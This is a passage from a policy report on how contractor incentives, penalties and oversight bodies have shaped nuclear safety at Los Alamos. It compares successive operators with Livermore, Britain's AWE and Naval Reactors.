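Congress tried to restore some of that incentive in 1988 by letting DOE fine contractors that break nuclear safety rules, but the same law excused the University of California and several other nonprofit operators from paying. GAO lists penalties of $770,000 in June 2004 and $1.1 million in February 2007 for nuclear safety violations at Los Alamos, and the university's exemption covered both. In 2005 Congress ended the exemption for new contracts but capped a nonprofit's fines at the fee it earns in a year. The university therefore faced neither damages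 for a nuclear accident nor fines for nuclear safety violations during almost all of its time at Los Alamos.

### Los Alamos against Livermore

In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two have competed to design warheads since then. The winner gets years of funded work, because it normally looks after the warhead for as long as it is in service.

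The most open contest of recent decades was for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Los Alamos and Livermore both submitted designs, and NNSA chose Livermore's in March 2007. Congress then refused to fund the warhead, so Livermore gained little from winning. Existing work can also move between the laboratories. Los Alamos designed the W80, a cruise missile warhead, but by 2004 it was due to hand the yearly checks on the W80's detonators to Livermore, according to GAO. Livermore is responsible for designing the W87-1 warhead, for which Los Alamos is making pits, while Los Alamos leads work on the newer W93.

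This rivalry is much weaker than competition between firms. The government wants two design laboratories so that each can check the other's warheads, and it does not want to drive either out of business. The loser of a contest keeps its buildings, most of its staff and a large budget. The operators are also not fully separate. The University of California ran both laboratories alone for half a century and is still a member of both companies that now operate them.

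A design contest could still harm safety if managers neglected maintenance to pay for better experiments, or hid an accident that might embarrass them before Congress. The investigations of the plutonium exposures, the 2011 rods incident and the burst waste drum do not mention any such motive. Scientific prestige may have had a more indirect effect, because staff who saw safety rules as an obstacle to science had a reputation to defend. But people can care about their reputation without a rival, so staff at a university laboratory with no counterpart could have had the same attitude.

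### What the operator earns

The University of California had no shareholders, and its fee for running Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore was small. GAO's *Mission Support Challenges Remain at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2004) reports that in fiscal 2003 the university could earn up to $8.7 million for Los Alamos, of which $3.5 million was guaranteed and $5.2 million depended on performance. The maximum was about 0.5 per cent of the laboratory's $1.65 billion budget (author's calculation). For Livermore, the university could earn $7.1 million.

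In January 2001 NNSA extended both contracts without inviting other bids. Congressional committees wanted a competition, but NNSA officials believed that clearer targets and incentive fees would fix the university's management problems. New problems followed, including allegations that Los Alamos staff had used government purchase cards fraudulently. In December 2003 Congress ordered NNSA to put both contracts out to bid.

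NNSA then raised the fee it offered. GAO reports that bidders for Los Alamos could propose a maximum fee of between $53.4 million and $79.7 million a year, with 30 per cent fixed and 70 per cent dependent on performance. Los Alamos National Security, the consortium that included Bechtel, won the contract and could earn $51.3 million for performance alone in fiscal 2008. If the 30/70 split still applied, its total fee that year could have reached about $73 million, which is more than eight times the university's fee in 2003 and about 2.7 per cent of the budget (author's calculation).

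The consortium's performance pay did not always reflect the government's stated priorities. After years of lost and stolen secrets, NNSA had said that security was a key consideration in choosing the new operator. But GAO found that only $1.43 million of the $51.3 million depended on objective measures of security, and nearly all of that rewarded compliance with existing rules. The incentive for improving security across the laboratory in future was $30,000 for writing a plan. NNSA could also withhold money from a $10.3 million category based on its general judgement of how well the consortium led the laboratory, but security was one of 20 criteria in that category and had no fixed weight.

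The current contract has a similar imbalance. Triad could earn $28.5 million for performance in fiscal 2025, in addition to a fixed fee. NNSA divided this performance fee among six goals, with $10 million for weapons work. Worker safety shared a $4.3 million goal, "Mission Enablement", with security, finance, legal services, computing and purchasing.

In that year's evaluation, NNSA wrote that safety programmes were robust on paper but that workers used them inconsistently, which led to many incidents. After one electrical incident, more than 60 groups inspected their work areas and corrected 534 problems with electrical cords. NNSA also listed continuing failures to isolate equipment from its power supply before work, some of which caused electric shocks. Triad received 85 per cent of the money for that goal. It lost a total of $640,000 for all the shortcomings in those areas, or about 1.3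 per cent of the year's maximum fee (author's calculation).

That figure understates NNSA's power over Triad, because NNSA can also lower Triad's score on the weapons goal for unsafe work. But in 2025 it gave Triad 90 per cent for weapons work while noting breaches of operating discipline in PF-4. A manager who wanted a larger fee would have learned that producing pits mattered more than electrical cord safety.

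### Extra years for a score of 85

A contractor can also extend its contract by performing well. The 2006 contract ran for seven years, and the consortium could add up to thirteen more, one at a time. To qualify in a given year, it needed a score of at least 85 per cent on NNSA's evaluation and had to meet some additional criteria. Sandia's contract, signed a year or two earlier, was stricter. Its operator needed 90 per cent, which NNSA called "outstanding", and also had to save enough money to complete projects that lacked full funding.

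In its 2005 report on the stand-down, GAO objected to the lower threshold. Los Alamos had just shut down over safety and security problems, and GAO thought the laboratory's next operator should have to do outstanding work to stay longer. It recommended that DOE require this of all its contractors, and DOE generally agreed.

The threshold mattered because an extra year on the contract was worth far more than a few points on the score. If the consortium had scored 84 per cent in 2008 instead of 86, and its performance fee had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about $1 million. It would also have lost the chance to add a year to the contract, with a possible fee of about $73 million (author's calculation).

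Such a cutoff gives an operator a strong reason to avoid serious failures, but it also gives an operator scoring near it a strong reason to keep bad news from NNSA. GAO's proposal would have raised the cutoff to where a fairly good operator might expect to score, so it could have strengthened both effects.

Triad's scores show how much a five-point change in the threshold can matter. Excluding the fixed part, Triad earned 66 per cent of its performance fee in its first year, between 87 and 89 per cent in each of the next four, and 91 per cent in fiscal 2024 (author's calculation from NNSA 2024). In 2025 it earned 89 per cent. Under Sandia's rule, which Triad's contract does not have, it would have reached the old threshold in one year out of seven and the 85 per cent threshold in six. NNSA instead decides whether to take up options already in Triad's contract.

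### How real is the threat of replacement?

Los Alamos National Security could have run the laboratory for 20 years but left after 12. It failed to earn enough extra years on its contract, partly because of the waste drum that burst in 2014, and NNSA invited new bids. Since 2003, no operator of Los Alamos has been able to treat the contract as permanent.

The threat varies over time, though. In December 2022, NNSA (2022) announced that it had taken up all five of Triad's option years at once, extending the contract to October 2028. From then on, Triad could lose part of its fee for a bad year, but NNSA could remove it only by ending the contract early. NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts* explains that competitions take up officials' time and that bidders struggle to find enough good managers for several at once. NNSA therefore wants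 to hold one every other year across its eight sites. Its provisional schedule puts the next competition for Los Alamos in fiscal 2038, although NNSA has not yet decided whether to extend Triad's contract until then. The same document extends Livermore's contract, last put out to bid in 2007, to 2031.

The bidders are a small group of companies that know each other well. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites* describes how Fluor and Amentum won a contract worth up to $28 billion, but NNSA canceled the award and kept the existing operator, led by Bechtel. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists Bechtel and Amentum as partners at Livermore. Fluor is a subcontractor to Triad at Los Alamos. In August 2026, NNSA was considering proposals to run the Savannah River Site, where the second pit plant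 is to be built, and kept the existing operator for another year in the meantime (NNSA, 2026).

When an operator loses its contract, most of its employees keep their jobs and work for the new operator. Losing the contract threatens a few dozen senior managers and the companies that supplied them. It has much less effect on the glovebox workers and their supervisors, whose habits determine whether safety limits are obeyed.

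### Three operators at one laboratory

These changes of operator are a rough natural experiment. The buildings, the plutonium and most of the staff stayed the same while the operator's ownership and fee changed. The University of California, a nonprofit, ran Los Alamos for a small fee. Los Alamos National Security, which included companies with shareholders, ran it for a large one.

Triad is harder to classify. It is a limited liability company, but its three members are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation. None has shareholders. Commercial firms, including Fluor and the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, take part as subcontractors. Triad's maximum fee was $40.8 million in its first year, far below its predecessor's, and had risen to $50.8 million by 2025. Texas A&M's *Feds Extend Management Contract For Los Alamos National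 Lab* (2022) gives the laboratory's budget as $4 billion, so the fee that year was about 1.2 per cent of it (author's calculation).

| | University of California, to May 2006 | Los Alamos National Security, 2006 to 2018 | Triad, since November 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Public university | The university and three companies | Two public university systems and a nonprofit |
| Maximum yearly fee | $8.7 million (2003) | About $73 million (2008) | $40.8 million (2019) to $50.8 million (2025) |
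| Fee as a share of budget | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.2% (2022) |
| Recordable injuries | 217 cases in 2004 | 105 cases in 2008 | 21% fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024 |
| Serious events | Plutonium exposures in 2000 and 2003 | Criticality pause in 2013, waste drum in 2014 | Glovebox fires in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |

The consortium with the large fee did well on ordinary injuries. Clark's *LANL Posts Lowest-ever Illness And Injury Rate* reports the laboratory's own figures from the day Triad took over. The recordable injury rate fell from 3.43 in 2006 to 0.71 in September 2018, and the rate of injuries that kept people off work or restricted their duties fell by 89 per cent.

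The laboratory's starting rate of 3.43 may make the improvement under the consortium look larger than it was. The Department of Energy's *Los Alamos National Laboratory 2008 Illness and Injury Surveillance Report* shows recordable cases falling from a peak of 217 in 2004, so there were at most 217 in 2006. If the workforce was at least as large as in 2007, the 2006 rate was at most about 2.7 (author's calculation). The laboratory's figure probably covers more people, such as subcontractors, but Clark does not explain it. Holian's figure for 2003, which also included everyone on the site, was only 1.9.

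The decline also began two years before the consortium arrived. DOE describes the decline as consistent with the trend at most of the sites it monitored. DOE also links it to the laboratory's preparations, from 2006, to qualify for a federal safety award, which were at least partly the consortium's work. The 2008 rate, 1.19 per 100 workers, also looks slightly too low. That December the laboratory took about 640 craft workers and equipment operators onto its own payroll. They were counted in the workforce for the whole year, but their injuries were counted for only a few weeks. Without them the rate would have been about 1.3 (author's calculation).

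Livermore went through the same kind of change in October 2007, when a company that included Bechtel and the university replaced the university alone. The Department of Energy counted 135 recordable cases there in 2008, after several years of steady or falling rates, and 75 in 2010. But Livermore had lost many employees by then, which would have reduced the count anyway. Two laboratories improved under similar new operators, but most sites that had kept their old operators improved too. The change of operator may have helped, but most of the improvement would probably have happened without it.

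On the serious hazards, however, GAO reports that the consortium had promised to bring the safety documents of all but one of the laboratory's nuclear facilities up to standard by the end of 2007, but in November of that year two of the 19 facilities complied. In July 2007 an area of PF-4 that stored used solvent was 40 per cent over its criticality limit, and in September the laboratory suspended work there over nuclear safety. The consortium had inherited most of these problems, but it had seven years to fix the criticality programme before the 2013 pause, and during that time it lost most of its specialists.

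Los Alamos became better at preventing everyday injuries under a profit-making consortium, while its control of plutonium stayed poor or got worse. This may be because the consortium concentrated on what NNSA could easily count, or because companies like Bechtel, which build power stations and refineries, know more about working safely with ladders and cranes than with plutonium.

Several things weaken any conclusion about the operators. The government replaced them after bad periods, which are often followed by better ones even if nothing is done. Accidents can also have causes that predate the operator. The amount and type of plutonium work changed, and round-the-clock operations began only under Triad. And according to Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Management Program Moves Ahead Without Protests*, the University of California was part of all three operators, so Los Alamos has never been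 run without it.

### Lax academics or profit-seeking managers?

People who worked on Los Alamos's problems drew opposite lessons from them. Many officials blamed academic management, because they thought the university let scientists treat precautions as optional. NNSA officials told GAO that a root cause of the stand-down was a culture that did not prioritise safety and security in daily work. The remedy was to bring in industrial companies and pay them for results.

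Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied American weapons scientists since the 1980s, argued that this remedy caused the damage. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), a summary of his case by SAGE Publications, begins in 1999 with Wen Ho Lee, a scientist who had downloaded secret computer codes. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences and dropped 58 of them, but politicians and journalists treated his behaviour as typical of the laboratory. The FBI gave weapons scientists lie detector tests and pulled some out of bed at night for questioning. The 2004 stand-down followed, and then the arrival of the Bechtel consortium.

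Gusterson thought morale was the worst in the laboratory's history. The new managers had not risen through the ranks and had less rapport with the scientists, who published far fewer papers than before. Staff also came under pressure not to raise concerns that might affect managers' bonuses. If he is right about that, the performance fee discouraged staff from reporting problems, and a reliable organisation depends on those reports.

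He blames Bechtel for a tenfold rise in the fee, but the government had offered a fee of roughly that size before Bechtel won the contract. This strengthens his broader point that politicians and administrators are responsible for the laboratory's decline. His evidence on published papers is about science rather than safety. Profit cannot explain the plutonium exposures and criticality failings that predate the consortium.

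If lax academics were the problem, as the officials concluded, industrial managers should have solved it, but the worst breakdown in criticality safety came seven years after those managers arrived. The best evidence that the managers made the problem worse is still Bowen's account of why the specialists left.

Livermore is the most useful check on both explanations because it had the same academic operator as Los Alamos and then a similar commercial one. Its plutonium building also stopped work over safety deficiencies in January 2005, while the university was in charge, and had resumed only some activities by October. But DOE did not give Livermore the red grade for criticality safety that Los Alamos received in 2016, and Livermore's specialists used wider safety margins in 2013. Neither academic laxity nor profit explains this difference between laboratories with such similar operators.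 Livermore had an easier job, which explains part of it. By 2012 NNSA had moved most of Livermore's weapons-grade plutonium elsewhere, while Los Alamos was preparing to make more pits.

Triad returned the laboratory to nonprofit owners, which should have helped to settle the argument over whether the type of owner affects safety. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Injuries at Los Alamos continue to decline* (2026) reports that recordable cases fell by 21 per cent in 2025, and that more than a quarter of the cases were slips, trips and falls. The criticality programme has more staff, and NNSA thinks it is maturing. But PF-4 still has preventable fires and breaches of procedure. All three operators have struggled to make people follow the rules for handling plutonium, which suggests that the type of owner matters less than either side believed.

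### Britain takes its laboratory back

Britain has gone further than the United States in removing profit. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs and makes British warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. The government ran it directly until 1993, then handed its management to private contractors. From 2000 a consortium managed it, made up in its final years of Lockheed Martin, Jacobs and Serco. In November 2020 the Ministry of Defence announced that it would end the contract early, and it took ownership of AWE on 1 July 2021.

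AWE was already publicly funded and had no British rival. The change removed the operator's profit and the threat of replacement by another bidder, the two market pressures that remain at Los Alamos. It is therefore a cleaner test than Triad's arrival there, because Triad still earns a fee and will eventually have to compete for its contract.

The ministry said that ownership would simplify its relationship with AWE and give better value for money. Earlier in 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, had found that a new building for assembling warheads at Burghfield was about six years late and more than £1 billion over budget. Safety was not the main reason for the decision. AWE had accidents under private management, but the British government did not conclude that profit had caused them. A fire in an explosives building injured a worker in 2010, and in 2017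 a contractor narrowly escaped serious injury from an electrical fault, for which a court fined the company £1 million.

AWE's first five years of public ownership are too short to show whether catastrophe has become less likely, just as seven years of injury rates were too few to rank the American laboratories. Any improvement would also be hard to attribute to the change of owner alone, because AWE is replacing many of its old buildings at the same time.

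## Who checks the laboratories, and has the checking worked?

The Department of Energy (DOE) regulates nuclear safety at its own sites. A company that runs a commercial reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a separate federal agency that can order the reactor to shut down. PF-4 needs no NRC licence. DOE owns the building, writes the safety rules, pays for the work and decides whether the operating contractor has broken the rules.

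Five bodies do most of the checking at Los Alamos, and their powers differ widely.

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | How it can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor's own safety staff | Daily work and records | A halt to unsafe work | Discipline for employees |
| NNSA's field office | Daily work and safety documents | Changes to safety documents, or no restart | A lower performance fee, through NNSA |
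| DOE's enforcement office | Records and witnesses after a suspected violation | Little directly | Fines for the contractor |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | By law, whatever it considers necessary | Reports from DOE, but no safety measures | None |
| New Mexico Environment Department | Hazardous waste | Inventories, clean-up and removal by a deadline | Fines and loss of permits |

### What each body does

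The contractor's employees find many of the faults because they are in the building every day. In the first half of 2013, for example, they found most of PF-4's criticality infractions. But they also miss some faults. DNFSB reports that in May 2026, workers training to inspect containers noticed a 2.84-litre container in a glovebox where the limit was 2.2 litres. The breach was in the lowest risk category, but it had lasted about two months and earlier inspections had overlooked it.

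NNSA's field office can overrule the contractor. It approved PF-4's new safety basis in February 2026 with conditions, and Triad had to submit a revised version in May. But the office belongs to the agency that needs the pits, and NNSA has often relied on contractors to judge themselves. Auditors of the three weapons laboratories criticized both this reliance and the local offices' inadequate oversight in 2007, according to Claims Journal's news report *GAO*. An NNSA spokesman called the audit "a little misleading" because many of the problems concerned ordinary worker safety rather than nuclear safety. Nine years later, NNSA's yearly evaluation of Los Alamos still drew partly on the contractors' self-assessments, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

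DOE's enforcement office investigates suspected violations of nuclear safety rules, but the head of NNSA issues any fines to NNSA's contractors. The office cannot fine DOE itself, so it cannot penalize officials if they postpone earthquake-resistant fans for PF-4, for example.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 as an independent adviser. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation, which the energy secretary must answer but may reject. DOE rejected the board's 2019 recommendation on the tritium buildings at the Savannah River Site. The board could only ask for yearly reports on what DOE was doing instead, and it complained that DOE had missed the one due in April 2026 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

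New Mexico gets its power from hazardous chemical waste laws, which cover plutonium waste only if it also contains regulated chemicals. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of these laws, but Congress gave them that power later that year. The state can therefore fine DOE for violations involving waste drums, but it cannot regulate how workers handle plutonium inside a PF-4 glovebox.

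### Years between a warning and a remedy

Eight years passed between NNSA's 2005 finding against the criticality programme at Los Alamos and the 2013 pause. Jerry McKamy, a physicist who had complained to NNSA's leadership about criticality safety, later worked for the safety board. In a 2016 article quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, he wrote that DOE and its contractors were "not capable of anticipating and preventing serious criticality safety problems" and had persistently ignored written warnings. McKamy was a party to the dispute, but the eight-year delay supports his criticism.

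A regulator with the power to close PF-4 could have forced the laboratory to supply the missing documents in 2005. It might still have hesitated to stop the country's only pit work over documents when nobody had been hurt.

### The plan for an outside regulator

In the 1990s DOE nearly gave up regulating itself. In 1995 an advisory committee, led by former heads of the NRC and the federal workplace safety agency, recommended that outside bodies regulate nearly all safety at DOE's nuclear sites. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, accepted the principle and in December 1996 proposed a gradual transfer of nuclear safety to the NRC. The two agencies then tested the idea at three sites, none of them a weapons laboratory. NRC staff reviewed each site, including Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as if the NRC were its regulator.

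The NRC concluded that it could regulate such sites with few changes to its existing rules. DOE, by then under Bill Richardson, was not convinced that the benefits would justify the cost and disruption, and it stopped pursuing the plan in 1999. The plan did face real difficulties, since many DOE buildings predated modern licensing standards and it was unclear whether the department or its contractor should hold the licence. But DOE also stood to lose power under the plan, and it had a large say in whether the trial had succeeded.

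Congress could have made the change without DOE's support, but by 1999 the Wen Ho Lee affair had turned its attention from accidents to espionage. Congress created NNSA that year, so the weapons laboratories got a new manager but no outside nuclear regulator.

### What the penalties cost

DOE can punish an operator by fining it or by paying less of its performance fee. The fee cuts have been much larger.

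| Fiscal year | Failing | Penalty | Fee available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Nuclear safety violations | Fine of $770,000, which the university did not have to pay | $8.7 million |
| 2004 | Weak control of classified material | Fee cut of $5.1 million | $8.7 million |
| 2014 | The burst waste drum and other problems | Fee cut of about $57 million | About $63 million |
| 2016 | Shortcomings in work that included pits | $3.7 million withheld | $14.4 million for that category |
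| 2025 | Shortcomings in safety and support services | $640,000 withheld | $4.3 million for that goal |

The fines had little force. Claims Journal puts the penalties for safety violations between 2000 and 2007 at nearly $3 million for Los Alamos and $808,000 for Livermore. The University of California was exempt, so at least $1.87 million of the Los Alamos total went unpaid (author's calculation). Even a fine that an operator had to pay would have been small compared with the cost of a shutdown. A 2013 internal estimate obtained by the Center for Public Integrity put the lost productivity from idling PF-4's plutonium work at more than $1 million a day.

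The centre concluded that penalties across the weapons complex were typically small compared with the contractors' profits. Reif's *Safety at Nuclear Sites Scrutinized* reports that Frank Klotz, then head of NNSA, disagreed and said the agency had withheld more than $82 million at Los Alamos between 2013 and 2016 over safety and operational problems. This shows that NNSA could penalize a contractor heavily when it chose to. But most of the money must have been withheld in a single year, fiscal 2014, when the consortium lost about nine-tenths of its fee.

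NNSA was far more lenient about criticality safety. In its 2016 evaluation it complained that improvements were "moving at an unacceptably slow pace", yet it paid the consortium 74 per cent of the fee for the category that included pit work. The consortium's own neglect had helped cause the shutdown of PF-4, but NNSA explained the fee by saying that the laboratory had exceeded expectations in preparing to restart the facility.

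The penalties seem to have depended more on visible damage than on danger. The burst drum closed a national repository and cost more than $1 billion, so NNSA could hardly overlook it. The loss of criticality specialists also endangered workers, but it happened gradually and had no obvious consequences until the building closed. An operator that learned from these penalties would put more effort into avoiding public embarrassment than into keeping its specialists.

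### Fewer overseers with less access

By the end of May 2026, NNSA's Los Alamos field office had about 75 per cent of its target staff. Its managers expected to lose several more people within months, many of them involved in safety oversight. According to DNFSB, the target was out of date because NNSA had set it before the pace of work increased. If the work had grown by a fifth, the office would have had only about 63 per cent of the staff it needed (author's calculation). Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB inspectors raise concerns over NNSA staffing at Los Alamos* (2026) notes that the inspectors did not identify any oversight task that the office had dropped. The office was setting priorities according to risk and available staff.

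In January 2026 the safety board told Congress that DOE had been slow to answer its requests for information but had not formally denied any. Over the next six months DOE explicitly refused eight requests, and the board described its difficulties as "the most significant in its history". NNSA stopped letting the board's staff listen to a regular call in which its sites discuss safety problems. It also withdrew the board's access to meetings and reports in Nevada and stopped cooperating with a review of electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas.

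Most of the refusals concerned sites other than Los Alamos, where the board's inspectors kept working. But DOE also left some requests about pit production unanswered. For example, DOE had finished a special study of the pit mission, but the board was still asking for the study in April, more than two months after the board's deadline.

Several of the refusals stemmed from a memo of 10 March 2026, signed by an official in DOE's clean-up office and by James McConnell, the NNSA official who had criticised Los Alamos's progress at the 2017 hearing. In the memo, they told field offices to cooperate with the board within its legal authority, but to withhold information and refer the request to headquarters if they thought it might fall outside that authority. They also told the offices not to share draft safety standards. DOE argued that the board is an adviser, and that the department must protect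 its internal deliberations and keep the final decision as owner of the sites.

DOE is right that the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot direct DOE's operations, but its case for limiting the board's access is much weaker. The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, and the board argues that the energy secretary can refuse only a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. DOE's memo also cites the rule that the board does not oversee the safety of the weapons themselves, but it omits the next sentence of the law, which entitles the board to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

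DOE had tried something similar in 2018. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that at a hearing that August, the board's staff described trouble getting information under a new DOE policy, including documents about safety at PF-4. Officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety. Congress then amended the law to limit the secretary's power to refuse access and to confirm that the board could see internal deliberations. However, the board had no power to make DOE comply.

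DOE was also rewriting the rules that the board wanted to see. In May 2026 it set expiry dates for several of its regulations. The board had asked for a memo about removing the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle from all DOE directives and regulations. This principle requires employers to reduce radiation doses even below the legal limit where they reasonably can. The two workers exposed in August 2003 received doses below the limit, so without the principle a similar exposure might break no dose rule. Critics of the principle say it makes employers spend heavily to avoid doses too small to cause measurable harm. They may be right, but DOE stopped using the system through which its own safety experts and the board commented on such changes.

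The board had too few members to resist much. It should have five, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and it needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum in early 2025, and Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that Thomas Summers's departure that October left Patricia Lee as the only member. After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations, according to The Spokesman-Review. Tri-Valley CAREs, a campaign group, wrote after the July report that neither the president nor Senate Republicans had pushed to fill the seats. Lee's term ends in October 2027, and members can rarely stay past their terms, so the board could then have no members.

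Lee told the energy secretary that some DOE officials were using the missing quorum as a reason not to answer the board, and that the law required DOE to cooperate anyway. Public funding did not prevent this. The federal government pays for the board, appoints its members and owns the sites they inspect, so it can weaken the board by leaving seats empty.

### New Mexico's order on 2,600 drums

New Mexico has its own inspectors and legal powers, independent of the federal government. On 4 December 2026 its environment department issued an "imminent and substantial endangerment" order over 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at Los Alamos, some of them deteriorating. ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026) reports that the order requires a full inventory and sets a deadline of 31 December 2031 for removing the waste. DOE could be fined $5,000 a day if it fails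 to comply.

New Mexico has been trying for years to get waste like this moved. DOE missed the agreed deadline of June 2014 after the burst drum closed the repository, and the new deadline is seventeen and a half years later. The state proposed fines of about $54 million over the accident and related violations. DOE settled by agreeing to fund roughly $73 million of road, water and other projects in the state.

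DOE did not immediately comment on the December order. Federal officials had said earlier that the drums were protected, and a contractor had just announced 89 shipments of old waste from Los Alamos in the year to September, more than twice as many as the year before. A truck can carry up to 42 standard drums, so 62 full loads would be enough for all 2,600 (author's calculation), and transport alone should not take five years. But workers must first establish what each old drum contains and repack the unsafe ones, and a mistake in such work caused the 2014 accident.

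The threatened fines of $5,000 a day would come to about $1.8 million a year, less than 0.05 per cent of the laboratory's 2022 budget (author's calculation). Federal taxpayers would pay, and the officials who had delayed the work would lose nothing personally.

New Mexico has more leverage through the permit for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which takes waste from more than a dozen government sites. On the same day as the order, the state moved to revoke the permit, although the repository will stay open while officials draft a new one. Closing it would hurt DOE badly but would also leave the drums stuck at Los Alamos, so the state is more likely to use the permit to set conditions. Earlier in 2026 the New Mexico Environment Department (2026) proposed that old waste from Los Alamos make up 55 per cent of everything buried at the repository from 2027 and 75 per cent from 2032. The proposal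 would also have required all the old waste stored above ground in the laboratory's main disposal area to be removed by July 2028, well before the deadline in the December order.

Idaho's experience suggests that legal pressure can change DOE's priorities. According to New Mexico's figures in Nuclear News' *New Mexico holds DOE’s feet to fire in removal of LANL waste*, DOE buried five times as much waste from Idaho National Laboratory as from Los Alamos between 2021 and 2025. Since 1995 Idaho has had a court-enforced agreement that lets it block shipments of spent nuclear fuel into the state if DOE misses its deadlines. Idaho also had a lot of waste to move, so the agreement probably explains only part of the difference.

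An order does not guarantee quick action, though. In February 2026 the New Mexico Environment Department issued one about an 11.8-acre landfill at Los Alamos, where DOE wants to postpone the clean-up. The *Administrative Compliance Order* (2026) bound DOE, NNSA and both contractors at the site. DOE and N3B, the clean-up contractor, contested it and asked for a hearing. In April the state accused DOE of backing away from a 2023 settlement about the repository, according to Nuclear News' *New Mexico comes after DOE again on WIPP waste* (2026).

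### Do governments punish their own bodies less?

New Mexico's difficulty in punishing DOE may be common when one government body regulates another. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this by comparing public and private facilities that do the same job under the same US environmental laws. Their data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 large water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

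They expected public bodies to break the rules more often than private firms. A private firm can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. They also expected regulators to be more lenient with public bodies, which have political allies and often provide a service that nobody else can. They point out that the Environmental Protection Agency could not realistically threaten to put the US Navy out of business.

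Their statistical models controlled for the state, the year, the facility's type or size, its past record, and poverty, income and unemployment in the surrounding county.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | About 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent air violations | About 20% more likely |
| Drinking water violations that threaten health | 14% more |
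| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more |
| A fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | About 1% less likely, not statistically significant |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely, not statistically significant |

Some of the percentage differences are small in absolute terms. Only about 5 per cent of the power plants and hospitals were serious air violators in a given year, so a 20 per cent increase means about one more violator per hundred facilities. The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is fairly consistent for power plants, hospitals and water utilities. But when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

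The evidence that regulators punish public bodies less rests mainly on fines for air violations, where the difference is about five percentage points. The other two enforcement results point the same way but could be due to chance. Public hospitals and utilities may also have harder jobs than private ones, in ways that county statistics do not capture. A regulator might reasonably be lenient with a struggling public hospital.

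Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments (only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal), and they answered to an outside regulator, while DOE regulates its own nuclear safety. But Los Alamos has all the features that, according to the theory, make regulators lenient. The laboratory has powerful supporters in Congress, nobody else makes pits, and for years the law exempted its university operator from fines. If regulators are lenient with public hospitals for such reasons, DOE has stronger reasons to be lenient with PF-4.

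Konisky did not think privatisation was the obvious remedy. He said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that it could reduce accountability, and that governments could instead give public bodies stronger incentives and more help to comply. Los Alamos supports his caution, because the consortium that took over in 2006 could be fined, but DOE decided how severely to punish it and still needed the laboratory's pits.

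## Which organisations with similar hazards did better, and what did they have?

Los Alamos has no commercial equivalent, but other public bodies with the same kind of funding run reactors or dismantle warheads, and private companies run nuclear power stations. Around 2000, about half of the US nuclear plants lost their protection from market competition while the rest kept it. This split is the closest thing to a direct test of whether such protection makes organisations safer on average.

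### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, has the best reputation for nuclear safety in the US government. It is a joint office of the Navy and DOE, and its DOE side is part of NNSA. It is just as insulated from the market as the laboratories, since Congress pays for it and the Navy cannot get its reactors anywhere else.

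NASA studied the Naval Reactors programme for lessons it could use in human spaceflight. According to NASA (2003), the programme had by then put reactors in 210 ships and run them for more than 5,400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident.

The Navy's record is much more informative than the one at Los Alamos. If accidents happen at a steady rate, 5,400 reactor-years without one make a rate above about one per 1,800 reactor-years unlikely. By the same method, 68 years without a criticality accident at Los Alamos rule out only a rate above about one per 23 years (author's calculation, at 95 per cent confidence). But accident counts alone do not show that the Navy did better than private companies. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 3,000 reactor-years by 2003, with one major accident, at Three Mile Island. If both fleets had the same accident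 rate, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a single accident happened in the commercial fleet (author's calculation).

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the programme in 1948 and directed it for 34 years. His successors, also admirals, serve eight-year terms, which NASA calls the longest chartered tenure in the military. In 2003 the headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, and 25 section heads reported to the director. The same office wrote the technical requirements for every reactor and checked that shipyards, laboratories and crews met them.

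The sections' responsibilities deliberately overlapped. If a valve failed, for example, the engineers responsible for valves, those responsible for the surrounding pipes and the officer responsible for the ship all worked on the problem. All the technical managers affected by a critical decision had to agree to it, so a project manager could not approve a shortcut alone. The heads of the laboratories wrote to the director every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships wrote every three months, or monthly during maintenance.

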